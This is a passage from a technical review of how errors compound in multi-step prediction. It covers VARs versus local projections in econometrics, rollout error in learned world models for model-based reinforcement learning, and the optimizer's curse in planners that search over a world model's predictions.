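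Nobody observes the true response in real data, so the large comparisons use simulated economies. Li, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2022), in *Local Projections vs. VARs*, drew 6,000 small economies of five variables each from a statistical model of 207 quarterly US series. They used half to study interest-rate changes and half to study government spending. No VAR with a finite number of lags describes these economies exactly. In the median economy, lags beyond the fourth account for 23% of the total size of the coefficients.

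Local projections had little bias and a lot of variance, and VARs had the reverse. An economist would have to weight squared bias about four times as heavily as variance to be indifferent between them. Mean squared error weights the two equally, so VARs did clearly better by that measure. Li and colleagues often did better still with shrinkage, which pulls noisy estimates toward a smooth curve or toward simpler dynamics. It greatly reduced the variance and usually added only moderate bias. Smoothed local projections did best at short horizons, and VARs, with or without shrinkage, did best at longer ones.

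The design favors the VAR at long horizons because all 6,000 economies are stationary. Every true response eventually dies out, and a stable VAR's estimates must do the same. Montiel Olea and colleagues ran a similar study in 2025 with 200 stationary and 200 non-stationary economies. In the non-stationary economies, the VAR's bias remained substantial at long horizons.

### Narrow intervals in the wrong place

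The comparisons so far have been between single best guesses. Economists also report how uncertain a guess is, usually with a confidence interval, and the iterated method does much worse on these intervals. An interval's coverage is the proportion of samples in which it contains the true value, which should be 90% for a 90% interval. The standard 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

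A VAR computes the response at every horizon from a few precisely estimated one-step coefficients, so the standard error of the response is small, and in a stable model it eventually shrinks toward zero as the horizon grows. That standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between samples if the model were right. If past shocks have a small lingering effect that the model omits, the interval stays about as wide, but the estimates vary around the wrong value. A bias of one standard error lowers the coverage of a 90% interval to 74%, and a bias of two lowers it to 36%, so the same bias does more harm when the interval is narrower.

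Montiel Olea and colleagues proved how large the bias can get. Let $s_I$ and $s_D$ be the standard errors of the iterated and direct estimates, $T$ the number of observations, and $m$ the share of the one-step model's error variance that comes from omitted past shocks. In large samples, when $m$ is small,

$$\frac{|\text{bias}|}{s_I} \le \sqrt{Tm}\,\sqrt{\frac{s_D^2}{s_I^2}-1}.$$

The number of variables, the number of lags and the horizon affect the limit on the VAR's bias only through the ratio of the VAR's standard error to the local projection's. For any model, some pattern of omitted shocks makes the bias reach this limit. In an example from Montiel Olea and colleagues, there are 100 observations, omitted shocks make up 1% of the error variance, and the ratio is 0.4, which is roughly the median beyond one year in four published applications they replicated. The VAR's bias can then reach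 2.29 of its standard errors, which reduces the coverage of its 90% interval to 26%.

Keeping $Tm$ at 1, as in that example, the formula gives these worst cases:

| VAR standard error relative to local projection | Largest bias, in VAR standard errors | Lowest coverage of a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 1.02 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 46% |
| 0.4 | 2.29 | 26% |
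| 0.3 | 3.18 | 6% |

Montiel Olea and colleagues argue that real economies can come close to these worst cases. In their numerical examples, the harmful patterns are ordinary ones, such as an effect that builds up for a while and then fades, which economic theories of learning or adjustment costs also predict. Testing the model offers little protection. A natural test checks whether the VAR and the local projection disagree by more than chance would explain. When $Tm$ is 1 and the pattern is the worst possible, this test detects the problem only 26% of the time at the 10% significance level and 17% at the 5% level.

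They also simulated 5,000 samples of 240 quarters from Smets and Wouters's well-known 2007 model of the economy. The AIC typically chose two lags. With that choice, the VAR's intervals fell materially short of their nominal coverage at all but very short horizons, while the local projections' intervals came close to it. The misspecification was much larger here than in the table. Omitted shocks made up about 12% of the error variance with two lags and about 4% with four, so $Tm$ was roughly 29 and 10. Samples of 2,000 quarters gave similar results, so a longer record would not have solved the problem.

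### Why direct intervals hold up

A local projection with a few lags leaves out the same distant past as a VAR, but its bias is negligible in large samples. Leaving a variable out of a regression causes a bias proportional to the variable's effect on the outcome times its correlation with the regressor of interest, after allowing for the controls. In a local projection, the regressor of interest is effectively the part of today's reading that the included lags don't predict. This part is almost entirely new shock, which is unrelated to the past, so the correlation is small. The omitted effect is also small, which makes the product tiny. If each is around 0.1, the bias is around 0.01, while the sampling error with 100 observations is around 0.1. In a VAR, an omitted effect of 0.1 causes a bias of about 0.1, which is as large as the sampling error.

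Montiel Olea and colleagues call this property double robustness. It holds even when the misspecification is large enough that a test would almost certainly detect it in a large sample, but it requires the regression to include the most important lags. Without any lagged control, the local projection in their simple example has a bias about as large as its standard deviation, so direct estimation alone doesn't provide this robustness. The theorem concerns the response to a shock, so it doesn't show that the interval around an ordinary direct forecast is reliable.

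### No free lunch

The trade-off from adding lags also affects intervals. In the Smets–Wouters simulations with four or eight lags, the VAR's intervals had close to nominal coverage up to about as many quarters ahead as there were lags, but over that range they were essentially as wide as the local projection's. Further out, they were again too narrow. Montiel Olea and colleagues' "no free lunch" result proves that, in general, the VAR's worst-case bias is small only when its standard error is close to the local projection's.

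Another remedy is to keep the short VAR and widen its interval to allow for the largest plausible bias, but this rarely helps. When $Tm$ exceeds 4, the widened interval is longer than the local projection's, and when $Tm$ is 2.25, it is at best moderately shorter. The economist also has to choose a value for $m$, though the data contain little information about it.

Plagborg-Møller and Wolf worked on both the 2022 simulation study and the 2025 primer, which seem to give opposite advice. The simulation study recommends shrinkage unless the researcher cares overwhelmingly about bias. In the primer, Montiel Olea and colleagues advise economists to use local projections, or VARs with very many lags, and discourage shrinkage. The advice differs because the estimates have different uses. Accepting a small bias can lower mean squared error if it greatly reduces variance, but the same bias can make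 a confidence interval unreliable because the lower variance makes the interval narrower. Economists should therefore use different estimators on the same data depending on whether they want the best single guess or a trustworthy range.

### Averaging the two

If the two methods make different errors, a weighted average might do better than either. Montiel Olea and colleagues derive the weights that minimize the worst-case mean squared error. The local projection gets a share of $Tm/(1+Tm)$, which is half when $Tm$ is 1 and 80% when it is 4. In the Smets–Wouters model, the share is 91% with four lags in the VAR and 64% with twelve. This rule again requires knowing $m$, and it gives the same weight at every horizon.

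Nemtyrev and Boldea (2026), in *Targeted Local Projections*, get the weight from the data, separately for each horizon. In its simplest form, the weight on the local projection is

$$\max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{s_D^2-s_I^2}{d^2}\right),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two estimates. The numerator is the squared difference one would expect from chance alone if the VAR were right. With standard errors of 1 and 0.5, a difference of 0.8 gives all the weight to the VAR, a difference of 1 gives the local projection a quarter, and a difference of 2 gives it 81%.

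One test of averaging a VAR with a local projection used simulated data based on the Smets–Wouters model, with 200 and 800 observations and a VAR of eight lags. At the model's own level of misspecification, the plain VAR had the lowest error, and the average was close behind at most horizons. When the misspecification was doubled or quadrupled, the average had a lower error than the VAR. The average's coverage was near 90% at first, got worse as the misspecification grew, and recovered once the weight had shifted to the local projection. The method is weakest when the misspecification is large enough to bias the VAR but too small for the difference between the estimates to reveal it reliably. The bootstrap used to measure uncertainty can't correct for this, because it generates artificial samples from the fitted VAR, and the VAR is exactly right in those samples.

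In their application to US data from 1954 to 2019, the two methods diverge over time in their estimates of how a one-percentage-point rise in the federal funds rate, the central bank's main policy rate, affects GDP. With eight lags in the local projection and four in the VAR, the estimates are fairly close after two years, at 3.1% and 4.1% below the level GDP would otherwise have reached. After four years, the local projection estimate is only 0.4% below that level and no longer statistically significant, while the VAR estimate is still 4.1% below and significant. The average, at 1.1% below, is not significant.

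Nemtyrev and Boldea cite as an advantage of their averaging method that it finds significant effects where the local projection doesn't. Some of those findings come from the VAR alone. For GDP after one year, the average puts no weight on the local projection and reproduces the VAR's estimate of 2.4%, so the validity of its narrower interval depends on the VAR being nearly right at that horizon.

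## Errors in rollouts of learned world models

A vector autoregression can be iterated to predict the effects of a single shock over time. A planner with a world model does a similar calculation for a whole sequence of actions, usually with a neural network in place of the linear equations. Most research on errors in these rollouts comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take and uses a learned model so that it needs fewer real trials.

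### Two sources of error

*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two errors that occur together in a rollout. The first is that the model is imperfect and makes some mistakes even on real states. The second is that after the first step its input is also wrong, because it is the model's own previous output. That output may be a state that cannot occur in the real environment, and the model was not trained on such states.

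The second error can ruin a model that is nearly perfect on real states. *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) uses a simple game called Shooter, in which a spaceship fires at three targets. The player loses a point for each shot and gains ten for each hit, plus ten more if the hit is in line with the target's bullseye, a white dot that moves back and forth. The model predicts each pixel of the next screen from the nearby pixels on the current one. A single screen doesn't show which way a dot is moving, so the model can't predict the dots, but it can predict everything else exactly.

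Even so, the version with the lowest possible one-step error is useless for planning. Its first imagined screen has errors around the dots, a pattern that never appears in the real game. The next prediction starts from that pattern and adds more errors. After a few steps, the model predicts that the targets have probably disappeared, so a planner that relies on these rollouts has no reason to shoot.

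### How fast errors can grow

Let $s_t$ be the real state, $\hat s_t$ the predicted state and $f$ the model, and suppose that the real and imagined runs use the same actions. Then the error after one more step has two parts:

$$\hat s_{t+1}-s_{t+1} = \big[f(\hat s_t)-f(s_t)\big] + \big[f(s_t)-s_{t+1}\big].$$

The second bracket is the model's mistake on a real state. Suppose it is never larger than $\varepsilon$. The first bracket is the effect of starting from the wrong input. Suppose that two different inputs never lead to outputs more than $L$ times as far apart. This $L$ is the largest amplification factor the model has anywhere, which mathematicians call its Lipschitz constant. If $e_t$ is the size of the error at step $t$, then

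$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \varepsilon.$$

The rollout starts from a real state, so $e_0 = 0$. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ after one step, $\varepsilon(1+L)$ after two and $\varepsilon(1+L+L^2)$ after three. After $h$ steps,

$$e_h \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^h-1}{L-1},$$

or $h\varepsilon$ when $L$ is exactly 1.

| $L$ | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.5ε | 9.9ε | 10ε |
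| 1 | 10ε | 50ε | 100ε |
| 1.01 | 10.5ε | 64ε | 170ε |
| 1.1 | 16ε | 1,164ε | 137,796ε |

When $L$ is 0.9, old errors shrink at each step, and the total never exceeds $10\varepsilon$. When $L$ is 1, errors add up without shrinking or growing. When $L$ is 1.1, the upper limit on the total is about $16\varepsilon$ after ten steps but more than $1{,}000\varepsilon$ after 50. A model can therefore look accurate in a short test rollout and be useless over a long one.

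*Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, by Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, gives a short proof for the case where error grows exponentially. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) extends the argument to models that output a probability distribution over next states. It measures error by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one would have to move probability to turn the predicted distribution into the true one.

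Another way to split the error is to compare the model with the real system at the *predicted* state. The amplification factor is then that of the real system, which training can't change, and $\varepsilon$ has to cover the model's mistakes on predicted states. Ordinary validation misses those mistakes because it tests the model on real states, as with the Shooter model, which predicts well from real screens but poorly from screens it generated.

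*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes limiting the model's $L$ during training as a way to control compounding error. But some real systems amplify small differences. If the distance between nearby states of a pole near its tipping point grows by 10% per step, a model restricted to $L = 0.9$ will wrongly predict that the states move closer together.

The survey also describes an upper bound on the error in total reward that grows with the square of the horizon. If each step has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of going wrong, the chance that the rollout has gone wrong by step $t$ is at most $t\varepsilon$, and summing the possible loss over $h$ steps gives roughly $h^2\varepsilon/2$. No amplification factor appears because the calculation already assumes that everything after the first mistake is worthless.

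### What real rollouts do

The total error reaches the limit $\varepsilon(L^h-1)/(L-1)$ only if every new error is as large as possible and points in the direction that the model stretches most. Errors in random directions partly cancel. With $L = 1$, fifty independent errors of size $\varepsilon$ typically add up to about $7\varepsilon$ instead of $50\varepsilon$. The error in many state variables also has a fixed maximum, since a pixel can't be brighter than white and a joint's angle can't be off by more than half a turn.

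The largest stretch in a single step can also differ greatly from the long-run growth. In the earlier example where a second hidden component feeds into the first, every disturbance eventually dies out, but a single step can lengthen an error by a factor of 1.53. The formula's upper bound is therefore about three billion $\varepsilon$ after 50 steps, while a constant mistake of $\varepsilon$ in the second component produces an error of about $97\varepsilon$ in the first.

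Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, measured how rollout errors grow. They trained neural one-step models on simulated linear systems with three state variables, varying the eigenvalue, which sets how quickly the system damps or amplifies a disturbance in the long run. In stable systems, the error grew over a short horizon and then levelled off. As the eigenvalue approached 1, accuracy fell quickly, and above 1 the errors grew too fast to plot.

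Other properties mattered less. More noise made the predictions less accurate but did not make their errors grow faster. Going from 3 to 81 state variables did not notably affect error growth either, as long as the system's one-step stretch stayed bounded. Changing the network's depth, width or training-set size made little difference on the linear systems. The choice of model type mattered more on three simulated robot tasks, but no type was best on all three.

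An error that levels off can still be large. Lambert and colleagues found that, in most cases, the error levelled off when the predictions were already useless for control. On their linear systems, a model that always predicted zero had errors comparable to the neural network's. A stable rollout can stop getting worse because it has lost all information about where it started, just as the iterated temperature forecast eventually returns to the seasonal average.

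### Training on the model's own rollouts

If the trouble is that a model has no training on its own outputs, one can add those outputs to the training data. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, call their version of this Data as Demonstrator. It works as follows:

1. Fit a one-step model to pairs of consecutive states from recorded sequences.
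2. Start the model at the beginning of each sequence and roll it out to the same length.
3. Pair each predicted state with the real state that came one step later in the record, and add these pairs to the training data.
4. Refit the model and repeat, keeping the version that does best on held-out sequences.

The added pairs train the model to return from a wrong state to the correct path. The method needs no new measurements, which is useful because a real system often can't be put into the states that a bad model predicts. Training is still ordinary one-step regression on a larger data set, whereas the multi-step training discussed for linear systems changes the loss.

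One of the clearest gains from training a model on its own rollouts is on data from a toy car on a slot-car track, to which Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues fitted a linear model with hidden states. Standard fitting produced an unstable model whose largest eigenvalue was 1.0122, so an error in the corresponding direction grows 38-fold over 300 steps. Training the model on its own rollouts lowered the largest eigenvalue to 0.9986, at which such an error shrinks by about a third over 300 steps. With the track's length set to 1, the typical error over 300 steps fell from 0.54 to 0.029. Over 50 steps, the two models' errors were almost equal, at 0.0125 and 0.0120.

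On a second slot-car recording, where the standard model was already accurate, the error over 300 steps fell only from 0.0087 to 0.0079. The gain also depends on the kind of model. Data as Demonstrator reduced the multi-step error on simulated helicopter data by 43% with one regression method but by only 0.3% with another.

Talvitie adapted the idea to agents that act. The algorithm runs the real game and the model side by side with the same actions, and trains the model to predict the next real screen from the model's current screen. To choose an action, the planner simulates 50 random continuations of 15 steps for each option and chooses the one with the highest average reward. When the game had moving bullseyes, the agent learned to play well only if its model had been trained on the model's own rollouts. That model still could not predict the bullseyes, but its predicted screens recovered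 from the errors.

When the bullseyes stayed still, a perfect model was possible, and ordinary training did better than training on rollouts. Training on rollouts gives the model corrupted inputs to learn from, which are of little use when the model could be exactly right.

Randomness causes a more basic problem. If a coin lands heads in the real environment but tails in the rollout, and then stays still in both, the training pair has tails as its input and heads as its target. This teaches the model that coins turn over by themselves. Talvitie shows that even a perfect model has a positive error on such pairs, and that the problem affects any method that compares sampled rollouts with real sequences. His guarantees therefore cover only deterministic environments, and only rollouts whose actions don't depend on the predicted states.

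Training rollouts can also be too long. Late in a bad rollout, the model's screen may contain no targets while the real one still has three. Training on this pair teaches the model that targets appear from nowhere, which makes the next round of rollouts, and the training pairs taken from them, even worse. With 15-step training rollouts, Talvitie's agent first improved and then got much worse, although a perfect model was available. Shorter training rollouts worked better. Using a separate model for each step of the rollout also worked better, because changing one of these models doesn't alter its own future inputs.

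In *Multi-timestep Models for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Benechehab, Paolo and colleagues (2023) instead trained a one-step model on a weighted sum of its rollout errors at several horizons, backpropagating through the model's repeated applications. Training on the two-step error alone made one-step predictions worse. Weights that shrank exponentially with the horizon worked best and clearly improved long-range predictions.

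They then trained agents on these models to swing up and balance a pole on a cart. The table gives the agents' average total reward in the real simulator, with 90% confidence intervals from three runs. Each column is a data set used to train the models, and the data sets differ in how skilled the recorded behavior was.

| Horizons in the loss | Random | Medium | Expert | Expert, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
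| 1 | 309 ± 20 | 813 ± 20 | 807 ± 57 | 580 ± 57 |
| 1–2 | 215 ± 71 | 813 ± 32 | 831 ± 44 | 539 ± 76 |
| 1–4 | 179 ± 29 | 832 ± 36 | 822 ± 57 | 639 ± 23 |
| 1–10 | 208 ± 42 | 842 ± 36 | 730 ± 148 | 558 ± 141 |

Better long-range predictions did not reliably produce better agents. The gains are too small to distinguish from chance with three runs. The drop in performance on random data is larger than the intervals, and Benechehab and colleagues attribute it to a random policy staying near its starting states, where long-range accuracy matters little. When the agent could keep collecting new data, the choice of loss function made no significant difference.

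### Short rollouts from real states

The error limit depends on the number of steps as well as on $L$ and $\varepsilon$, so another approach is to keep rollouts short. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, begin each rollout from a state that the agent has really visited. Their algorithm, model-based policy optimization, trains a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state:

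1. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store what happens.
2. Fit several neural models to the stored transitions.
3. Pick stored states at random and roll the models out from each one for $k$ steps, using the current policy and drawing one of the models at random for each step.
4. Improve the policy on the imagined transitions, and return to the first step.

Each rollout is short, but the starting points are spread across entire real runs, so the policy trains on imagined steps from every stage of the task. Rollouts that all began at the start of the task would need hundreds of steps to reach the later stages.

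Janner and colleagues first derived a limit on how far a policy's real reward can fall short of its reward in branched rollouts, and this limit was smallest when the model was not used at all. Let $\varepsilon_\pi$ measure how much the current policy differs from the one that collected the data, and $\varepsilon_m$ the model's error on those data. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, is the weight of a reward one step later. Apart from a common factor, extending the rollouts from $k$ to $k+1$ steps reduces the part of the limit that comes from outdated data by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ and increases the part that comes from the model by $\varepsilon_m + 2\varepsilon_\pi$. The increase is always larger than the reduction, even if the model makes no errors on the old data.

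The term $2\varepsilon_\pi$ appears because the proof assumes the worst about how the model generalizes to a new policy. Janner and colleagues measured this generalization and found that model error rose more slowly with policy change when the model had more training data. If $\varepsilon_{m'}$ is the model's actual error under the current policy, extending a rollout of $k$ steps is worthwhile as long as $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi > \varepsilon_{m'}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gives rollouts of 69 steps when the model's error is half the policy change, 11 steps when it is nine tenths, and none when the two are equal. The best length is therefore very sensitive to this ratio, which the agent can only estimate.

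Janner and colleagues report that agents trained with short branched rollouts needed less real data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods. The approach also worked on long tasks where other model-based methods failed completely. However, Lambert and colleagues point out that an agent using short rollouts gives up much of the foresight a learned model could offer.

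Another problem with a fixed rollout length is that the model may be more accurate in some states than in others. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains a second predictor to estimate how much model error would accumulate from each state, treating that error as if it were a reward, and uses the estimate to set the planning horizon. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) similarly adjusts rollout length in Janner and colleagues' algorithm, based on the model's own uncertainty. This helps only if the uncertainty estimate is reliable in unfamiliar states, where it matters most.

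### Predicting the outcome of a whole action sequence

A direct model avoids using its own predicted states as input. Asadi, Kim and colleagues train $H$ separate functions. The first predicts the state after one action, the second after two, and so on. Each function takes the real starting state and all the actions up to the step it predicts.

If the planner has a fixed list of actions, it applies the function for a list of that length. If a policy chooses the actions, the planner has to build the list as it goes. It predicts the next state with the one-action function, adds the action the policy would choose there to the list, and then applies the two-action function to the real starting state. A poor intermediate prediction can still lead the policy to choose the wrong action, and the later functions then predict the outcome of the wrong list. Direct prediction therefore only partly avoids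 compounding error, as Somalwar and colleagues also note.

Asadi, Kim and colleagues derive limits on the resulting error in total reward over $H$ steps. Each error in a one-step model counts again at every remaining step, which corresponds to an amplification factor of 1, whereas a direct model's errors each count once. For 20 steps, the limit is 190 times the one-step error for the one-step model and the sum of 19 direct errors for the direct model. The direct model therefore has the better guarantee if its average error is less than ten times that of the one-step model.

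In tests on three standard control problems, looking up to eight steps ahead and averaging over 100 runs, agents with the direct model consistently learned as well as or better than agents with the one-step model. Fitting eight functions takes about eight times the computation of fitting one, but planning took most of the time, and the total running time was always less than double.

An earlier version of the work, *Towards a Simple Approach to Multi-step Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and colleagues, 2018), compared the two kinds of model on the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Both models were trained on 100 recorded episodes. The one-step model was accurate for about three steps and then deteriorated rapidly. Ten steps ahead, it failed to capture the ball in every test example, while the direct model located the paddle and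 sometimes the ball. On a swinging two-link arm, however, the one-step model was more accurate at short horizons.

Direct prediction becomes harder to learn when the actions vary, because the number of possible sequences soon runs into the millions and a data set contains only those the agent tried. A direct model has to generalize from these whole sequences to new ones, whereas a one-step model can combine familiar steps into an unfamiliar sequence.

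A model can avoid the growing input by leaving out the actions and predicting where the agent will be in ten steps if it keeps behaving as it did in the data. Reinforcement-learning researchers have studied such models since the 1990s. The prediction holds only for the policy that produced the data, and Asadi, Misra and colleagues point out that this limits its use in planning. A planner has to predict what would happen if the agent behaved differently, so it would need a new model for each new policy. Lambert and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model takes the policy's parameters and the horizon as input. This input does not grow with the number of steps, but the method requires a controller simple enough to write as a formula.

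Some models jump several steps at a time, which places them between the one-step model and a single direct prediction. A model that jumps ten steps feeds back only nine predictions to reach step 100, while a one-step model feeds back 99. Benechehab and colleagues compared models with jumps of 1, 2, 4, 10, 50 and 100 steps on the cart and pole, running each up to step 100. Accuracy generally rose with the length of the jump. On data from random behavior, though, the models with short jumps were almost identical, and only jumps of 50 or 100 steps clearly helped.

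A model that directly predicts a state several steps ahead skips the states in between and the rewards the agent would collect there. Benechehab and colleagues therefore did not use these models for planning and used the multi-horizon loss instead. The missing states could matter more for safety than for reward, since a robot arm may end up in the right place after hitting something on the way.

Using a longer time step has a similar effect. Lambert and colleagues trained models on flight data from a 27-gram quadrotor recorded at two control frequencies. At the lower frequency, the same number of steps covers more time, and the predictions were clearly more accurate.

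### Drift in current world models

Most of these experiments used small networks on simple games or simulated machines. Current world models can generate video of traffic and of robots at work, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* still lists compounding error as an open problem and concludes that none of the remedies eliminates it. In generated video, a small mistake becomes part of the context for later frames. The mistake may be about an object's shape or speed, the moment of contact, or whether a hidden object still exists.

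Video involves far more steps than the earlier experiments. Generating one minute of video frame by frame, at 24 frames per second, takes 1,440 steps. If each step enlarged an error by 1%, the error would grow more than 1.6 million-fold. A frame-by-frame simulator that stays coherent for a minute must therefore damp most of its errors.

Damping can keep a generated video believable even when it is wrong. Suppose a truck blocks the view of a parked car, and the simulator then generates an empty curb where the car was. The street still looks normal, and later frames may too, but a planner might steer into the space where the car is. Common scores for generated video compare its overall statistics with those of real video, so they can miss this kind of error. The Shanghai team cites robot benchmarks in which realistic-looking predictions did not correspond to movements a robot could carry out.

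The team sorts the remedies into three groups. In the first, models such as PlaNet and the Dreamer series predict a compact internal state instead of pixels, so that errors in irrelevant visual detail don't feed into later predictions. Systems in the second group use ensembles and short rollouts instead of relying on one long rollout. The third group includes training a model to correct its own errors, planning at several time scales, and periodically returning to real observations.

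Restarting predictions from new observations has the most predictable effect. With $L = 1.1$, an accurate observation every ten steps keeps the error below $16\varepsilon$ throughout the run. Without one, the upper bound on the error reaches $1{,}164\varepsilon$ after 50 steps. But this helps only once the agent is acting, not while it is comparing plans.

Recent measurements differ on how much a model gains from training on its own rollouts. This training seems to explain why Dong and Mengaldo's iterated weather model beat their direct models. *Adaptive Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Data and Model Fusion of Complex Nonlinear* (2026) found little or no benefit in forecasts of two fluid flows, although the training took about three times as long.

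For the turbulent flow, the model trained on rollouts was less accurate than the one-step model over the first ten steps from all five starting points. Its accuracy matched the one-step model's only after both forecasts had diverged from the real flow. This is probably because this kind of model forecasts by random sampling, while the later steps of the training rollouts started from averaged predictions. Averages are smoother than individual samples, so the extra training still didn't include the kind of inputs the model receives in a real forecast.

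## Planning that favours the model's mistakes

The limits on rollout error hold for any sequence of actions, including one picked at random. But a planner carries out the plan with the best score. That score is probably too optimistic even if the model is right on average, just as the warmest of thirty resort forecasts is probably too warm.

### Why the winner looks too good

Suppose a planner compares several plans, each really worth 50 points. Its model scores each plan with an independent, normally distributed error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. A single plan scores 50 on average. The highest score averages 55.6 with two plans, 65.4 with ten, 75.1 with 100 and 82.4 with 1,000, but the plan the planner carries out is still worth 50 every time.

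Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler. *Search or Scoring?* (2026), a study of planners that use visual world models, gives the winning plan's overestimate as about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $N$ is the number of equally good plans. The approximation is meant for large $N$. For ten plans it gives $2.15\sigma$, while the exact figure is $1.54\sigma$.

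When the plans differ in real value, searching still helps. Suppose the true values also have a standard deviation of 10 around an average of 50. The best-scoring of 100 plans then has an average score of 85.5 and an average true value of 67.7, so half of its apparent advantage is real. In general, the real share is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+\sigma^2)$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true values. Given both numbers, a planner could make its forecast unbiased by shrinking its scores toward the average. This would not change the ranking, so the planner would still choose the same plan. In this setting, adding candidates increases the planner's overestimate of its chosen plan, but it also improves the plan.

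### Errors with a common cause

An error that raises every plan's score by the same amount doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. Misspecification is usually worse, because it raises the scores of only the plans that rely on what the model gets wrong.

Suppose a delivery robot's model treats a locked door as open. Ordinary routes are worth 50 points, and the model scores them correctly. One candidate route in a hundred goes through the door, and the model gives it 90 points although it is worth nothing. The scores have no random noise, so the robot heads for the door whenever its candidates include such a route. The table compares this model with the noisy one, whose plans are again all worth 50.

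| Candidates | Noisy model: predicted | Noisy model: real | Locked door: predicted | Locked door: real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 65.4 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 45.2 |
| 100 | 75.1 | 50.0 | 75.4 | 18.3 |
| 1,000 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 90.0 | 0.0 |

With 100 candidates, both planners predict about 75 points, but one gets 50 and the other 18. With 1,000 candidates, the robot is almost certain to choose the door. More search makes the real result worse here because the planner is more likely to find a plan that relies on the model's mistake.

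Averaging doesn't remove errors with a common cause either. If the noisy model scores each plan four times with fresh errors, averaging the scores halves the standard deviation, but the door route gets 90 points every time. These errors also matter more in long rollouts, where independent errors partly cancel. A plan that gains one undeserved point each time it uses a wrong rule gains ten by using it ten times, and a planner may well find that plan.

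The robot's model is exactly right about 99% of routes, so it would look excellent if its error were averaged over ordinary routes. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, bounds the planner's loss using the model's error on only two plans, the truly best one and the chosen one. A planner that chooses the highest-scoring plan tends to pick plans that the model overrates, typically ones that its training data don't cover. To correct this, *SAFER* proposes collecting data on such plans by staging failures for an expert to annotate and by continuing to train on the situations that the planner's own choices lead to.

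### One-step accuracy and planning success

Developers often judge a world model by its average one-step error on recorded data, which counts errors whether or not they affect a choice. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) separates the two kinds of error in a simulated grid world by adding different amounts of noise to variables that are relevant and irrelevant to the decision. When the noise in the relevant variables was held fixed, planning success stayed about the same while total error varied by a factor of at least 14. Two of the simulated models had total errors within 1% of each other, but their success rates differed by 60 percentage points.

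The noise in that experiment was artificial. In *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, Singh (2026) found a similar mismatch in trained models while reproducing LeWorldModel, a world model that predicts a compact summary of the next camera image. In the TwoRoom task, an agent has to reach a goal in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. The planner samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 whose predicted endpoints are closest to the goal. It then samples new sequences similar to those 30 and repeats this up to 30 times.

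Singh compared three trained versions of the model, two of his own and the one LeWorldModel's developers released. Assuming that nothing moves would give a one-step error of 1. The near goals are positions from 25 steps later in a recorded run, and the far goals are from 100 steps later. Each percentage is the share of 50 goals that were reached.

| Model | One-step error | Near goals, 50 steps allowed | Far goals, 50 steps | Far goals, 150 steps |
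|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's first version | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released version | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's corrected version | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Success rose with accuracy for near goals, but the least accurate model did best by a wide margin for far goals. The two more accurate models reached more far goals than random actions did, but they tended to overshoot. After 50 steps they were 122.5 and 116.6 units from the goal on average, compared with 111.1 for random actions and 40.5 for the least accurate model. With 150 steps, the corrected version ended as close to the goal as random actions did, and the released version was still farther away.

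Singh suggests that a more accurate model separates the candidates more sharply, so the planner commits to nearly maximal actions, which a score based only on the endpoint doesn't discourage. He hasn't tested this. The real cause could be that the two accurate models take in three camera frames at a time and the other takes in only one. He also trained each version only once. Because he didn't compare predicted scores with real ones, the reversal isn't direct evidence that the planner chose overestimated plans. It does show that one-step error can be a bad way to choose a model, since here it would have favoured a model that reached 26% of the far goals over one that reached 80%.

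Failures may also come from the planner's search. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts a failure as a search error if another planner would have avoided it with the same model, scoring rule and computing budget. A planner that sampled actions differently did better than the released planner in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. Some failures that appear to come from the model therefore occur because the planner missed a good plan.

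### Language models as simulators

Some agents use a language model to predict what would happen after each action they are considering. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of choosing actions this way in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out simultaneously. In each movement round, the agent drew up as many as 32 sets of orders. A fine-tuned language model predicted the board after each set, and the agent played the set predicted to give it the most territory.

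As the number of alternatives grew, the model's predicted gain for the chosen orders rose, but the real gain did not. The model predicted only one round ahead, so errors growing over a long rollout can't explain the gap.

The difficulty was that the model didn't have the other players' orders. When Ni and colleagues supplied them, the model predicted the whole board correctly in 77% of movement rounds, up from 1.9% with only the agent's own orders. More alternatives then did help. With ten of them, the agent did nearly as well as if it had used the game's real rules to predict each result.

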